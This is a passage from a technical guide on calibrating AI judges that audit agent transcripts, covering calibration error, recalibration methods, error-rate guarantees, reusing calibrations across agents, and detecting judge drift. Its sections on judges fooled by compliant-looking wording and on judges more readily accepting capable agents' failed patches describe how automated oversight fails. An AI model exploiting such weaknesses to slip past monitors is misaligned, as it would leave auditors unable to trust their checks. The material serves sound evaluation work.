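| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated judge lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident judge lie below it. ECE summarizes the diagram by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group or bin:

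ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09. This understates the problem for an auditor, who would most like to accept the verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.95 without reading the transcripts, because those verdicts are 15 percentage points less accurate than stated.

In this example each confidence level has its own bin. When confidence takes many values, evaluators have to group them, often into ten bins of equal width, and the grouping affects the ECE. Suppose 50 verdicts have a confidence of 0.82 and 45 of them are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and 40 are right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. If the two groups are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.08.

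Narrower bins avoid such cancellation but contain fewer verdicts, so chance produces larger gaps. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it counts all of these as error. If 200 verdicts from a perfectly calibrated judge fell evenly into ten bins between 0.5 and 1, the ECE would be about 0.07 on average. With 2,000 verdicts, it would be about 0.02. ECEs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same bins and similar numbers of verdicts. In the table, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.035. The 15-point gap on 100 verdicts is far too large to be chance, but the 5-point gap on 60 verdicts could be.

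The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better. A verdict at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the total if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.2045.

The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. A judge that attached 0.72, its overall accuracy, to all 200 verdicts would have an ECE of 0, although its confidence would be useless for choosing between them. Its Brier score would be 0.2016, slightly better than that of the judge in the table, because that judge's stated values are so exaggerated. Replacing each of the table judge's three confidence levels with its observed accuracy would reduce that judge's score to 0.1925,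 which is only a little better than 0.2016 because the levels separate right verdicts from wrong ones weakly.

An auditor who drew the labelled sample by verdict, as in the running example, has to apply the sampling weights here too, or plot separate diagrams for flagged and unflagged transcripts.

### Recalibrating the confidence

With enough verdicts labelled right or wrong, an evaluator can fit a function that adjusts each stated confidence to better match how often the judge is right. The common methods all fit this function to pairs of stated confidence and label, but they differ in the shape of the function.

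Platt scaling, which began as a way to calibrate the outputs of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, uses a logistic regression. It converts the confidence c into log-odds, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), and then calculates

new confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The regression chooses a and b to fit the labels. For the 200 verdicts, a is about 0.40 and b about 0.26.

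Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T, and calculates σ(logit(c) / T). A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes about 4.4 to 1.

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the labels as closely as possible without ever mapping a higher confidence to a lower value. It doesn't assume a fixed formula. In the example, it returns the observed accuracies. If 85% of the verdicts at 0.75 had been right, a higher share than at 0.95, it would have merged the two levels and given both about 0.82.

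| Method | What it fits | 0.95 becomes | 0.75 becomes | 0.55 becomes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (T = 2) | One number | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 | Fewest |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Few |
| Isotonic regression | One value per step | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Most |

Isotonic regression matches the 200 verdicts perfectly because it reproduces their accuracies, so the evaluator has to test it on other labelled verdicts, as with a tuned prompt. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which pools the verdicts of several judges, isotonic regression memorized the calibration data when the pooled scores had few distinct values. The paper calls Platt scaling the most robust default and recommends beta calibration, a related but more flexible method, when there is enough labelled data.

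Isotonic regression can work well with enough data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets. The ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. It rose in the other two, where it had started below 0.02.

Temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 0.5. The smallest Gemma model Shen tested answered only 25.5% of the science questions correctly but stated very high confidence. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. The same limit could affect a judge's flags when violations are rare. In the earlier example where 5% of transcripts were violations, only about one flag in seven was right, and no temperature could lower a confidence of 0.9 in such a flag to that rate.

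Recalibration also can't make a judge better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive a, leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged. An auditor who accepts the most confident half will therefore accept the same verdicts before and after recalibration. The usual measure of this order is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and the judge in the table has an AUROC of 0.62. Shen's largest Gemma model got 89.2% of the science questions right but had an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding its mistakes. Isotonic regression can even lose some of the order. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to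 5.3, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

The same method can recalibrate scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to map the scores of three AI judges onto those of an expert panel, fitting the map to 300 panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses. This removed the average offset between the judges and the panel, as the method ensures, and shrank the spread between the best and worst diagnostic model from 29% to 13%. The smaller spread may not be the true one, because a map fitted to noisy scores pulls its predictions towards the average.

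### A test on financial regulation

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested recalibration on a task where a wrong but confident verdict could do harm. The judge, the open model gpt-oss:120b, decided whether invented promotions for cryptoassets met two standards of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

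The judge's raw expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.22 and 0.27. Sarkar fitted Platt scaling on 20 scenarios and tested it on the other 80. The ECE fell to 0.04 for the first standard and 0.10 for the second. Recalibration clearly helped, but with only a few dozen test scenarios for each standard, chance could account for much of the remaining error.

Sarkar also tested promotions that violated a standard but had wording added that made them look compliant. The judge's accuracy stayed at 92% on the first standard but fell from 74% to 27% on the second. A calibration map fitted to ordinary promotions couldn't have corrected this. A yes/no judge that picks the more probable verdict is always at least 50% confident in it, so at 27% accuracy its average confidence would be at least 23 points too high.

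A second model agreed with the first only slightly better than chance on the altered promotions for the second standard (kappa 0.16). Sarkar concludes that the model is at fault, not the scenarios. But two judges would also disagree if the scenarios were ambiguous, and no independent person checked the labels. The model used as the judge also generated the scenarios, and Sarkar alone set the labelling rules. The benchmark therefore shows that a judge calibrated on ordinary texts can still have a serious weakness, but its figures are poor estimates of how often real promotions would fool a judge.

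### Accepting some verdicts and sending the rest to people

An auditor who wants to accept verdicts without reading the transcripts usually needs something firmer than a calibrated confidence, such as a statement that at most 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Selective acceptance can provide this. The auditor picks a confidence threshold, counts the errors among labelled verdicts above it, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. If the limit is low enough, the auditor accepts every verdict above the threshold and sends the rest to people.

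The usual upper limit on the error rate, called the Clopper-Pearson limit, is the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as the sample contains. Suppose 5% of the verdicts above a threshold are wrong. A random sample of n such verdicts contains no errors with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 verdicts and 4.8% for 59. The auditor therefore needs at least 59 accepted verdicts without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If the sample contains one error, the auditor needs 93 verdicts. To claim an error rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 without an error.

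Suppose 80 of the auditor's 150 labelled flags have a confidence of at least 0.9, and the raters rejected two of them. The observed error rate is 2.5%, but the upper limit is 7.7%, so the auditor can claim that fewer than 8% of such flags are wrong, but not fewer than 5%. At this threshold, the auditor would accept about 80 of the 150 flags that nobody has read and leave about 70 for people to review.

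That calculation assumes the auditor chose the threshold before looking at the labels. An auditor who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most favourable one has 20 chances to get a good result by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk of a false claim by 20, which raises the upper limit for two errors in 80 from 7.7% to 12%.

Shen applied such a correction to 22 combinations of model and test, using 200 labelled questions for each. Only three had a threshold at which the error rate was demonstrably below 20%. None had one for 10%, even with the strongest model, which answered 92% of the science questions correctly. When no threshold qualifies, the procedure sends everything to people. This is inconvenient, but in these cases 200 labels didn't provide enough evidence to accept any answers without review.

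Jung and colleagues test the thresholds in a fixed order, so they don't have to divide the risk among the tests. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step until the upper limit on the error rate exceeds the tolerated rate. If the first threshold keeps too few labelled items, the procedure stops immediately. With a tolerated error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, the first threshold must keep at least 22 labelled items, even if the judge makes no errors on them.

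### Escalating the uncertain cases

A verdict below the threshold can go to a more expensive judge instead of straight to a person. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) argues that calibrated confidence would let developers give clear cases to cheap models and save expensive judges or human reviewers for uncertain ones. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a judge's preference matches a human's and selects uncertain comparisons for human review.

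Jung and colleagues built an early version of such a system. Mistral-7B judged each pair of summaries first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the pair went to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, by the same rule, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. The researchers set the thresholds using 500 labelled pairs, aiming for 90% agreement with the human majority, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

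| Rule | Pairs that received a verdict | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4-turbo at a confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Accept GPT-4-turbo above the lowest threshold with an observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three-model system with upper limits | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rules gave verdicts on a similar share of pairs, but the one with upper limits reached the target nearly twice as often. A threshold chosen because the observed error rate is just below 10% leaves no margin for chance, so its failure about half the time is unsurprising. Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts in the three-model system, which also made it cheaper. All three models are now old. The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness.

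An escalation system also inherits the weaknesses of its first stage. Sarkar tested one in which a keyword counter handled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to the AI judge. On the altered promotions for the first standard, the system got every case wrong. The keyword counter gave wrong answers with high confidence, so none of these cases reached the judge, which got 92% of them right on its own.

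Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied selective acceptance to factual questions. Their judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its token probabilities are too close to even, it searches the web and judges again with the results in its prompt. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, set both uncertainty thresholds on half of the questions and tested on the other half. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

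With a tolerated error rate of 20%, the search increased coverage, the share of answers that received a verdict. When Qwen3-8B judged answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, coverage rose from 7% to 82%. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where an answer combines several facts, it rose from 40% to 85%. The average error rate stayed within the tolerated level in every setting.

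A limit of 20% was not very demanding, however, because Qwen3-8B with search results judged 79% of the NQ-Open answers correctly even without selection. Its coverage was 2% at a limit of 10% and zero at 5%. The search results also account for only part of the gain. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's coverage was 5% from memory alone and 74% with search results, but the second prompt reached 57% without them.

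The 82% also depends on thresholds that the researchers chose by searching many pairs on the labelled data, whereas their proof covers a pair fixed in advance. After they corrected for the search, coverage for Qwen3-8B fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They argue that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, and that a valid guarantee could achieve coverage closer to the uncorrected figures than to the corrected ones. That is plausible, but only the lower figures come with a guarantee for the chosen thresholds. An auditor could avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one set of labelled verdicts and calculating the limit on another.

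The reference labels are also a weakness, because another model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced them by comparing each answer with the dataset's reference answers. When the researchers used exact text matching instead, coverage for a larger judge on NQ-Open at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, partly because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

### Ranking without probabilities

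An auditor who can't fit or validate a probability can sometimes still decide what to read first. *Auditing the Judge* replaces the confidence threshold with a fixed review budget, such as the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. It reports no ECE because its detector's scores only rank items.

The detector reads the model's internal activations while the model judges an answer. When 5% of answers were reviewed, it found more errors than the judge's token probabilities did for all three models on both maths benchmarks. The largest difference was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where 6.1% of the answers were wrong. The detector caught 49% of these errors and the token probabilities caught 26%. Random selection would have caught about 5%. Among the unreviewed answers, 3.3% were wrong with the detector and 4.7% with the token probabilities. Fitting the detector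 took thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, and an auditor would need new labels to use it for another model or task.

On a limited budget, the auditor might read only the 40 least certain of the 150 unread flags. This doesn't require calibrated confidence, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the other 110. To report that rate, the auditor still has to label a random sample of those 110.

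## Testing whether a calibration holds for other models and tasks

The auditor's 300 labels measure one judge's error rates on one agent's transcripts. Using those error rates to correct the same judge's verdicts on a new version of the agent, or on a competitor's agent, saves several hundred labels but can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one.

### The assumption behind reuse

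Fiedler traces the case for reusing a calibration to Lee and colleagues, who showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid in a new collection if the judge's verdict depends only on an item's true label. The auditor's judge would then be equally likely to catch a violation regardless of the agent, the task or the transcript's length, and as likely to raise a false alarm on one harmless transcript as on another. This is a strong assumption to make about a language model. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where error rates vary with an item's features or difficulty.

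PPI needs no such assumption, because it uses labels from a random sample of the collection whose rate it estimates. But PPI gives no reason to expect that labels from one collection will work for another. In the earlier example, a new version breaks the rules in 30% of its runs, and the judge, with unchanged error rates, flags 27.3% of all transcripts. The table shows what each method would report if the auditor reused the old labels.

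| Method | What it carries over from the old labels | Estimate (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 95% | 30.0% |
| Plain PPI | An average error of −1.7 points | 25.6% |
| PPI++ or EIF | Violations in 70% of flagged and 3.3% of unflagged transcripts | 21.5% |

Only Rogan–Gladen remains valid under this shift. With reused labels, PPI++ and the EIF estimator remain valid under a different shift, in which the judge flags more transcripts but the same share of its flags is correct. Plain PPI remains valid only if the judge's average error stays the same.

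Retuning λ in PPI++ doesn't solve the problem. Fiedler shows that if two models share one calibration set and the judge has the same error rates on both, only λ = 1/J gives the right answer on average, which is the Rogan–Gladen correction again. Any method that shares a calibration this way has to divide by J, which also magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models.

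### Two agents with the same flagged share

Suppose the judge flags 15% of the transcripts from each of two agents, A and B. It catches 80% of the violations by either agent. Its specificity is 95% on A's transcripts but only 90% on B's, perhaps because B often does harmless things that look suspicious. The true rates are

θ_A = (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 13.3%

θ_B = (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 7.1%.

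An auditor with labels only for A would report a violation rate of 13.3% for both agents and conclude that they are equally safe, although A breaks the rules almost twice as often. If the judge flagged 16% of B's transcripts, the auditor using A's calibration would estimate B's rate at 14.7% and rank B as worse than A, although B's true rate would be 8.6%. Judging more transcripts would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong ranking.

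Fiedler derives the size of this error:

bias = [θ · Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) · Δspecificity] / J.

Each Δ is the judge's value for the new model minus its value for the model that supplied the labels, and J is the value for the latter model. For agent B the bias is 0.929 × 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.2 points. As with sampling error, a change in specificity causes far more bias than an equal change in sensitivity when violations are rare.

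### The difference in J as a warning sign

Fiedler proposes that, before trusting a corrected comparison, evaluators check J for each model and compute a confidence interval for ΔJ, the difference between the two values. If the interval excludes zero, sharing a calibration isn't defensible, but sharing may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero.

A shared correction can fail even when ΔJ is small or zero. Agents A and B have J values of 0.75 and 0.70, a difference that few calibration sets could detect. If the judge caught 85% of B's violations instead of 80%, J would be 0.75 for both agents, but B's true violation rate would be 6.7% and the shared calibration would still give 13.3%. The auditor should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

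Fiedler ran simulations with two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one set, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while the judge's quality varied. The intervals from a shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In the other set, J for the first model stayed at 0.3 while ΔJ grew from zero. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected verdicts and its intervals were less reliable. In both sets, the intervals from PPI++ with labelled outputs from both models contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time. A separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each model removed much of the bias but gave noisier estimates. These results show the model-specific methods under favorable conditions, because the simulated data satisfied their assumptions.

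### The reversal on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions whose answer key supplies the reference labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

A random third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the model already in use and Gemma 3 a new model being compared with it. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models' answers. The differences in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

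| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

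In biology, Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but both judges' raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction made the error worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected interval put Gemma 3 19 to 49 points behind Qwen, so an evaluator would have been confident of the wrong winner. The main cause was that the judge's sensitivity differed between the two models. Mistral Large accepted the reasoning behind 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and a correction fitted to Qwen counted most of the rejected correct answers as Gemma 3's mistakes. The problem was clear from ΔJ, which was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4 31B, with both intervals well below zero.

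In mathematics, the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both judges. The shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen, although the models were practically tied. When models perform this similarly, even a small difference in error rates is enough to produce a false lead.

PPI++ got the direction right in biology but estimated Gemma 3's lead at about three times its true size. Doubling the number of labels didn't help, and with Mistral Large the interval ran from 9.0 to 19.5 points and missed the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality, but at a J of 0.09 PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight, so its estimate is little more than the accuracy on the calibration questions. The single random split may have put too many questions that favoured Gemma 3 into the calibration set.

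An uncorrected comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts gave Gemma 3 a lead of 2.5 points over Qwen, almost exactly the true 2.6. But the errors cancelled out only because the verdicts overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, putting Gemma 3 at 72% instead of 33% and Qwen at 70% instead of 31%.

### When a new version changes what the judge reads

Newer judges have the same problem as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are small, old models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) analysed 35 public submissions of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, which differed mainly in the model behind it. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol read the agents' patches for 250 real software issues and decided whether each patch solved its issue. The reference labels came from the software's own tests.

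All three judges' errors depended on which agent had written the patch, even among patches for the same issue with the same test result. The judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern on the same issues. This association doesn't establish the cause, but stronger agents' failed patches may look more convincing.

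Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions, chosen in advance. Without correction, the judged difference between two versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

The algebra explains how a correction can do harm. Let D be the true difference between the versions, J the judge's value for the old version, and δ the amount by which the change in error rates shifts the new version's judged success rate. The error in the comparison is

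δ − (1 − J) · D without correction, and δ / J with the old calibration.

If D is 2 points, J is 0.7 and δ is 3 points, the error is 2.4 points without correction and 4.3 with it. The correction removes the error from D but magnifies the error from δ. Successive versions are usually close, so D is small and most of the error comes from δ.

Some of the increase to 19.5 points is probably sampling error, magnified by a small J, rather than a real change in error rates. In nearly a quarter of Li's resamples, the estimated J for at least one old version was zero or negative, which left the correction undefined. The tests are also an imperfect reference, and human reviewers have not yet checked the patches.

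### Errors that depend on the trajectory

A judge's error rates can differ between agents even if it isn't told which agent produced each transcript. Suppose the auditor's judge catches 90% of violations in short transcripts and 40% in long ones. If four-fifths of agent A's violations occur in short transcripts and four-fifths of agent B's occur in long ones, the judge's sensitivity is 80% for A and 50% for B.

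Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) study this mechanism in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labeled trajectories (records of the steps web agents took). Three judges recognized between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the trajectories, but 18%, 36% and 48% among the longest, which included runs cut off at a limit. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and they point out that it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

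A shared correction provably reverses the order of two agents exactly when the difference between their biases exceeds the true difference between the agents. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a reliable remedy. On trajectories where each verdict has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three independent verdicts has only a 35% chance.

Ameur and colleagues built a benchmark of four agents to measure how far off a shared correction can be. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration trajectories, which ruled out sampling error in the calibration. It was still wrong by as much as 24.5 points, and in 250 repetitions it never ranked the four agents correctly. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own trajectories kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the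 time. These main results are semi-synthetic, and the researchers say the method still needs to be tested on real agents with live judges.

An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues tested this in another simulation. They divided trajectories into 48 groups by length, task family and tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures per group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the new agent's trajectories. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, but the corrected rate was still wrong by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points.

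If some kinds of trajectory have no usable labels, the result should be a range. In one example, a fifth of the agent's trajectories had no usable labels, so its success rate could be anywhere from 44.5%, if all of those runs had failed, to 64.5%, if all had succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short trajectories to the others gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

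### Carrying confidence to another task

A map that recalibrates a judge's confidence can also fail in a new setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* examined 1,176 cases in which a map fitted on one task was applied to another, using 13 judges and eight tasks that ranged from school maths to summarization. The accuracy gap, which is the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks, predicted failure poorly. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

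A constructed example from the paper shows why the accuracy gap provides so little information about calibration. A judge gives half of the answers a confidence of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the old task, these values are exactly right. On the new task, 75% of the answers at 0.25 are correct and only 25% of those at 0.75. Overall accuracy is 50% on both tasks and the accuracy gap is zero, but every confidence value on the new task is off by 50 percentage points.

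The paper's formal test uses the related fact that the average calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. If labels from both tasks show that this difference must exceed the tolerated error, the evaluator can reject the map. But the test can never show that the map is acceptable, because even when the difference is small, overconfidence on some answers may be canceling underconfidence on others, as it does in the reversed example.

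It also rarely proves that a calibration has failed to transfer. In simulations built from the judges' real records, it detected none of the bad transfers with 256 labels per task and 12.8% with 1,024. The paper recommends using labels from the new task to fit a new calibration map instead. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 of these labels made confidence worse than the raw values in 9% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on the old task did so in 34%.

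That comparison changes both the labels and the method. Temperature scaling fitted on the old task did harm in only 13% of transfers, so most of the improvement seems to come from fitting one parameter instead of two to a very small sample. The new labels may matter more for stronger judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge in the study, Platt scaling raised the average Brier score by 0.052 when fitted on the old task and lowered it by 0.052 when fitted on 16 labels from the new one.

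Unlabelled items from the new task can't replace those labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old items that resemble the new ones, and in theory it works if only the mix of items has changed. The texts from the different real tasks had so little in common that weighting made no difference. The paper also proves that without labels from the new task, or some assumption about it, no method can guarantee good calibration there.

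### Testing the residual

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test of whether a calibration fitted on one model's answers gives the right average score for another model, which is the figure the evaluator wants to report. The calibration converts each judge score into a predicted reference score. The evaluator collects reference labels for a small random sample of the new model's answers and subtracts the prediction from each label. The average difference estimates how far the new model's calibrated average is from its true average. If it is clearly different from zero, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report an absolute figure.

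One test of whether a calibration holds used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations of models and prompts. A calibration fitted on the base configuration passed the test for a clone of it, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a configuration designed to be unhelpful, whose answers scored on average 0.31 below the calibration's prediction. All five configurations answered the same prompts, so a check for changes in the inputs would not have detected the failure.

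The experiment shows that the test can detect a large disagreement between two models, but deliberately unhelpful answers are an easy case, and the reference was GPT-5 rather than people. Like a mean offset, an average residual of zero can hide errors that cancel, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in ten bands of the score range when such errors matter.

The auditor can apply the test to agent B with the calibration from agent A. For A, a flagged transcript has a 71% chance of containing a violation and an unflagged one has a 3.1% chance. The auditor draws a random sample of 200 of B's transcripts for raters to label. The judge flagged 30 of them, and raters find violations in 11 of those and in 3 of the other 170. A's calibration predicts about 27 violations, but raters find 14. The average residual (actual minus predicted) is −6.3 points, with a 95% interval from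 −9.8 to −2.8, so the calibration doesn't hold for B.

This version of the test also fails when only the frequency of violations has changed and the judge's error rates have not. An auditor who plans to reuse the Rogan–Gladen correction should instead check whether the corrected violation rate agrees with the rate among the new labels.

### How many labels to draw and when to recalibrate

The number of fresh labels depends on how large an error the auditor can tolerate, which they should decide before looking at any. If the judge works about as well on the new agent as on the old one, a random sample gives the average residual roughly these margins:

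| 95% margin | Fresh labels per agent |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 90 |
| ±3 points | 250 |
| ±2 points | 570 |

The smallest of these samples would contain only about a dozen violations, so its margin is approximate. A weaker judge needs more labels.

The auditor draws the sample from all of the new agent's transcripts, and raters label it blind using the old rubric. The next step depends on the 95% interval for the average residual.

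- If the whole interval lies within the tolerated error, the auditor can reuse the calibration for this agent on this kind of task.
- If the interval excludes zero and extends beyond the tolerated error, the auditor recalibrates with labels from the new agent.
- If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the tolerated error, the sample is too small to decide. The auditor labels more transcripts or relies on the new labels alone.

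If the auditor will also report results by task or transcript length, they need to check the sensitivity, specificity and J for the new agent within those groups, even when the residual is near zero. A sample of this size will reveal only large differences.

To compare two agents, the auditor should give them the same tasks and label both agents' transcripts for a random sample of those tasks. Using the judge may save little work. In Li's study, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between agents by only 5%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few real differences to detect.

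Fresh labels are useful whatever the test's result, because PPI++ can use them immediately to estimate the new agent's rate. Reusing a calibration saves labels only after the test, on further transcripts from the same agent doing the same kind of work. Fiedler likewise concludes that evaluators often can't achieve part of the promised saving, since they need labels for each model to check whether sharing a calibration is justified. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new underlying model, its runs become much longer, or it takes on a new kind of task.

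## Detecting that the judge itself has changed

Suppose the auditor keeps running the judge on the same agent, and a month later the judge flags 19% of transcripts instead of 15%. Correcting for the old error rates now gives a violation rate of about 19% instead of 13.3%. The agent may have got worse, or the judge may have changed. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 95% to 90%, it would flag 19% of transcripts even though the agent still breaks the rules in 13.3% of its runs.

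When a product's average quality score falls, developers can't tell from the score alone whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a team that wrongly blames the product may roll back a healthy version, while a team that wrongly blames the judge may release a real regression.

Most judges are hosted models that users reach through a provider's programming interface (API), so the judge can change without the auditor doing anything. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that users have no guarantee that the model behind an API stays the same. Requesting a fixed, dated version reduces the risk, but Zhang and Yang warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) that the provider can still alter how it serves that version. An auditor who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids silent changes, but still needs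 to know how an upgrade affects the verdicts.

### Checking whether the model is the same

Some tests can detect a changed model without any human labels. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that sends a one-token prompt and records the token probabilities for a one-token reply. The probabilities vary slightly between calls even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares them statistically. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but only some APIs return the probabilities it needs.

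*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that detects changes in a model from its output alone. The method searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, then resends them at intervals and compares the results. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, it performed about as well as methods that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best output-only method.

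An alarm from either test shows that the model has changed, but not whether its verdicts on the auditor's transcripts have changed. A small update might leave every verdict the same. Verdicts may also change without any change to the model, for example if a colleague edits the judge's prompt. To find out how the scoring has changed, the auditor needs items with known labels.

### The anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels that the judge scores repeatedly. If the judge's scores on these items move away from the labels, the agent can't be the cause, because the set includes none of the agent's new runs.

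1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside labelled items and uses them for nothing else. Li used 200.
2. The current judge scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline. The judge doesn't have to be accurate at this stage, because the test looks only for a change in the gap.
3. During monitoring, the evaluator draws one anchor at random after every few live items, and the current judge scores it with the same prompt as the live items. Li did this after every fifth item.
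4. A statistical test tracks the gap on the anchors and raises an alarm if it moves up or down from the baseline.
5. A separate test tracks the judge's scores on live items and raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen.
6. A rule combines the two alarms.

A changed judge also affects the live scores, so it may set off the live alarm first. After a live alarm, Li therefore waits for a fixed number of items, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the product.

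| Alarm on live items | Alarm on anchors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| No | Yes | The judge changed |
| Yes | No, or only after the guard window | The product got worse |
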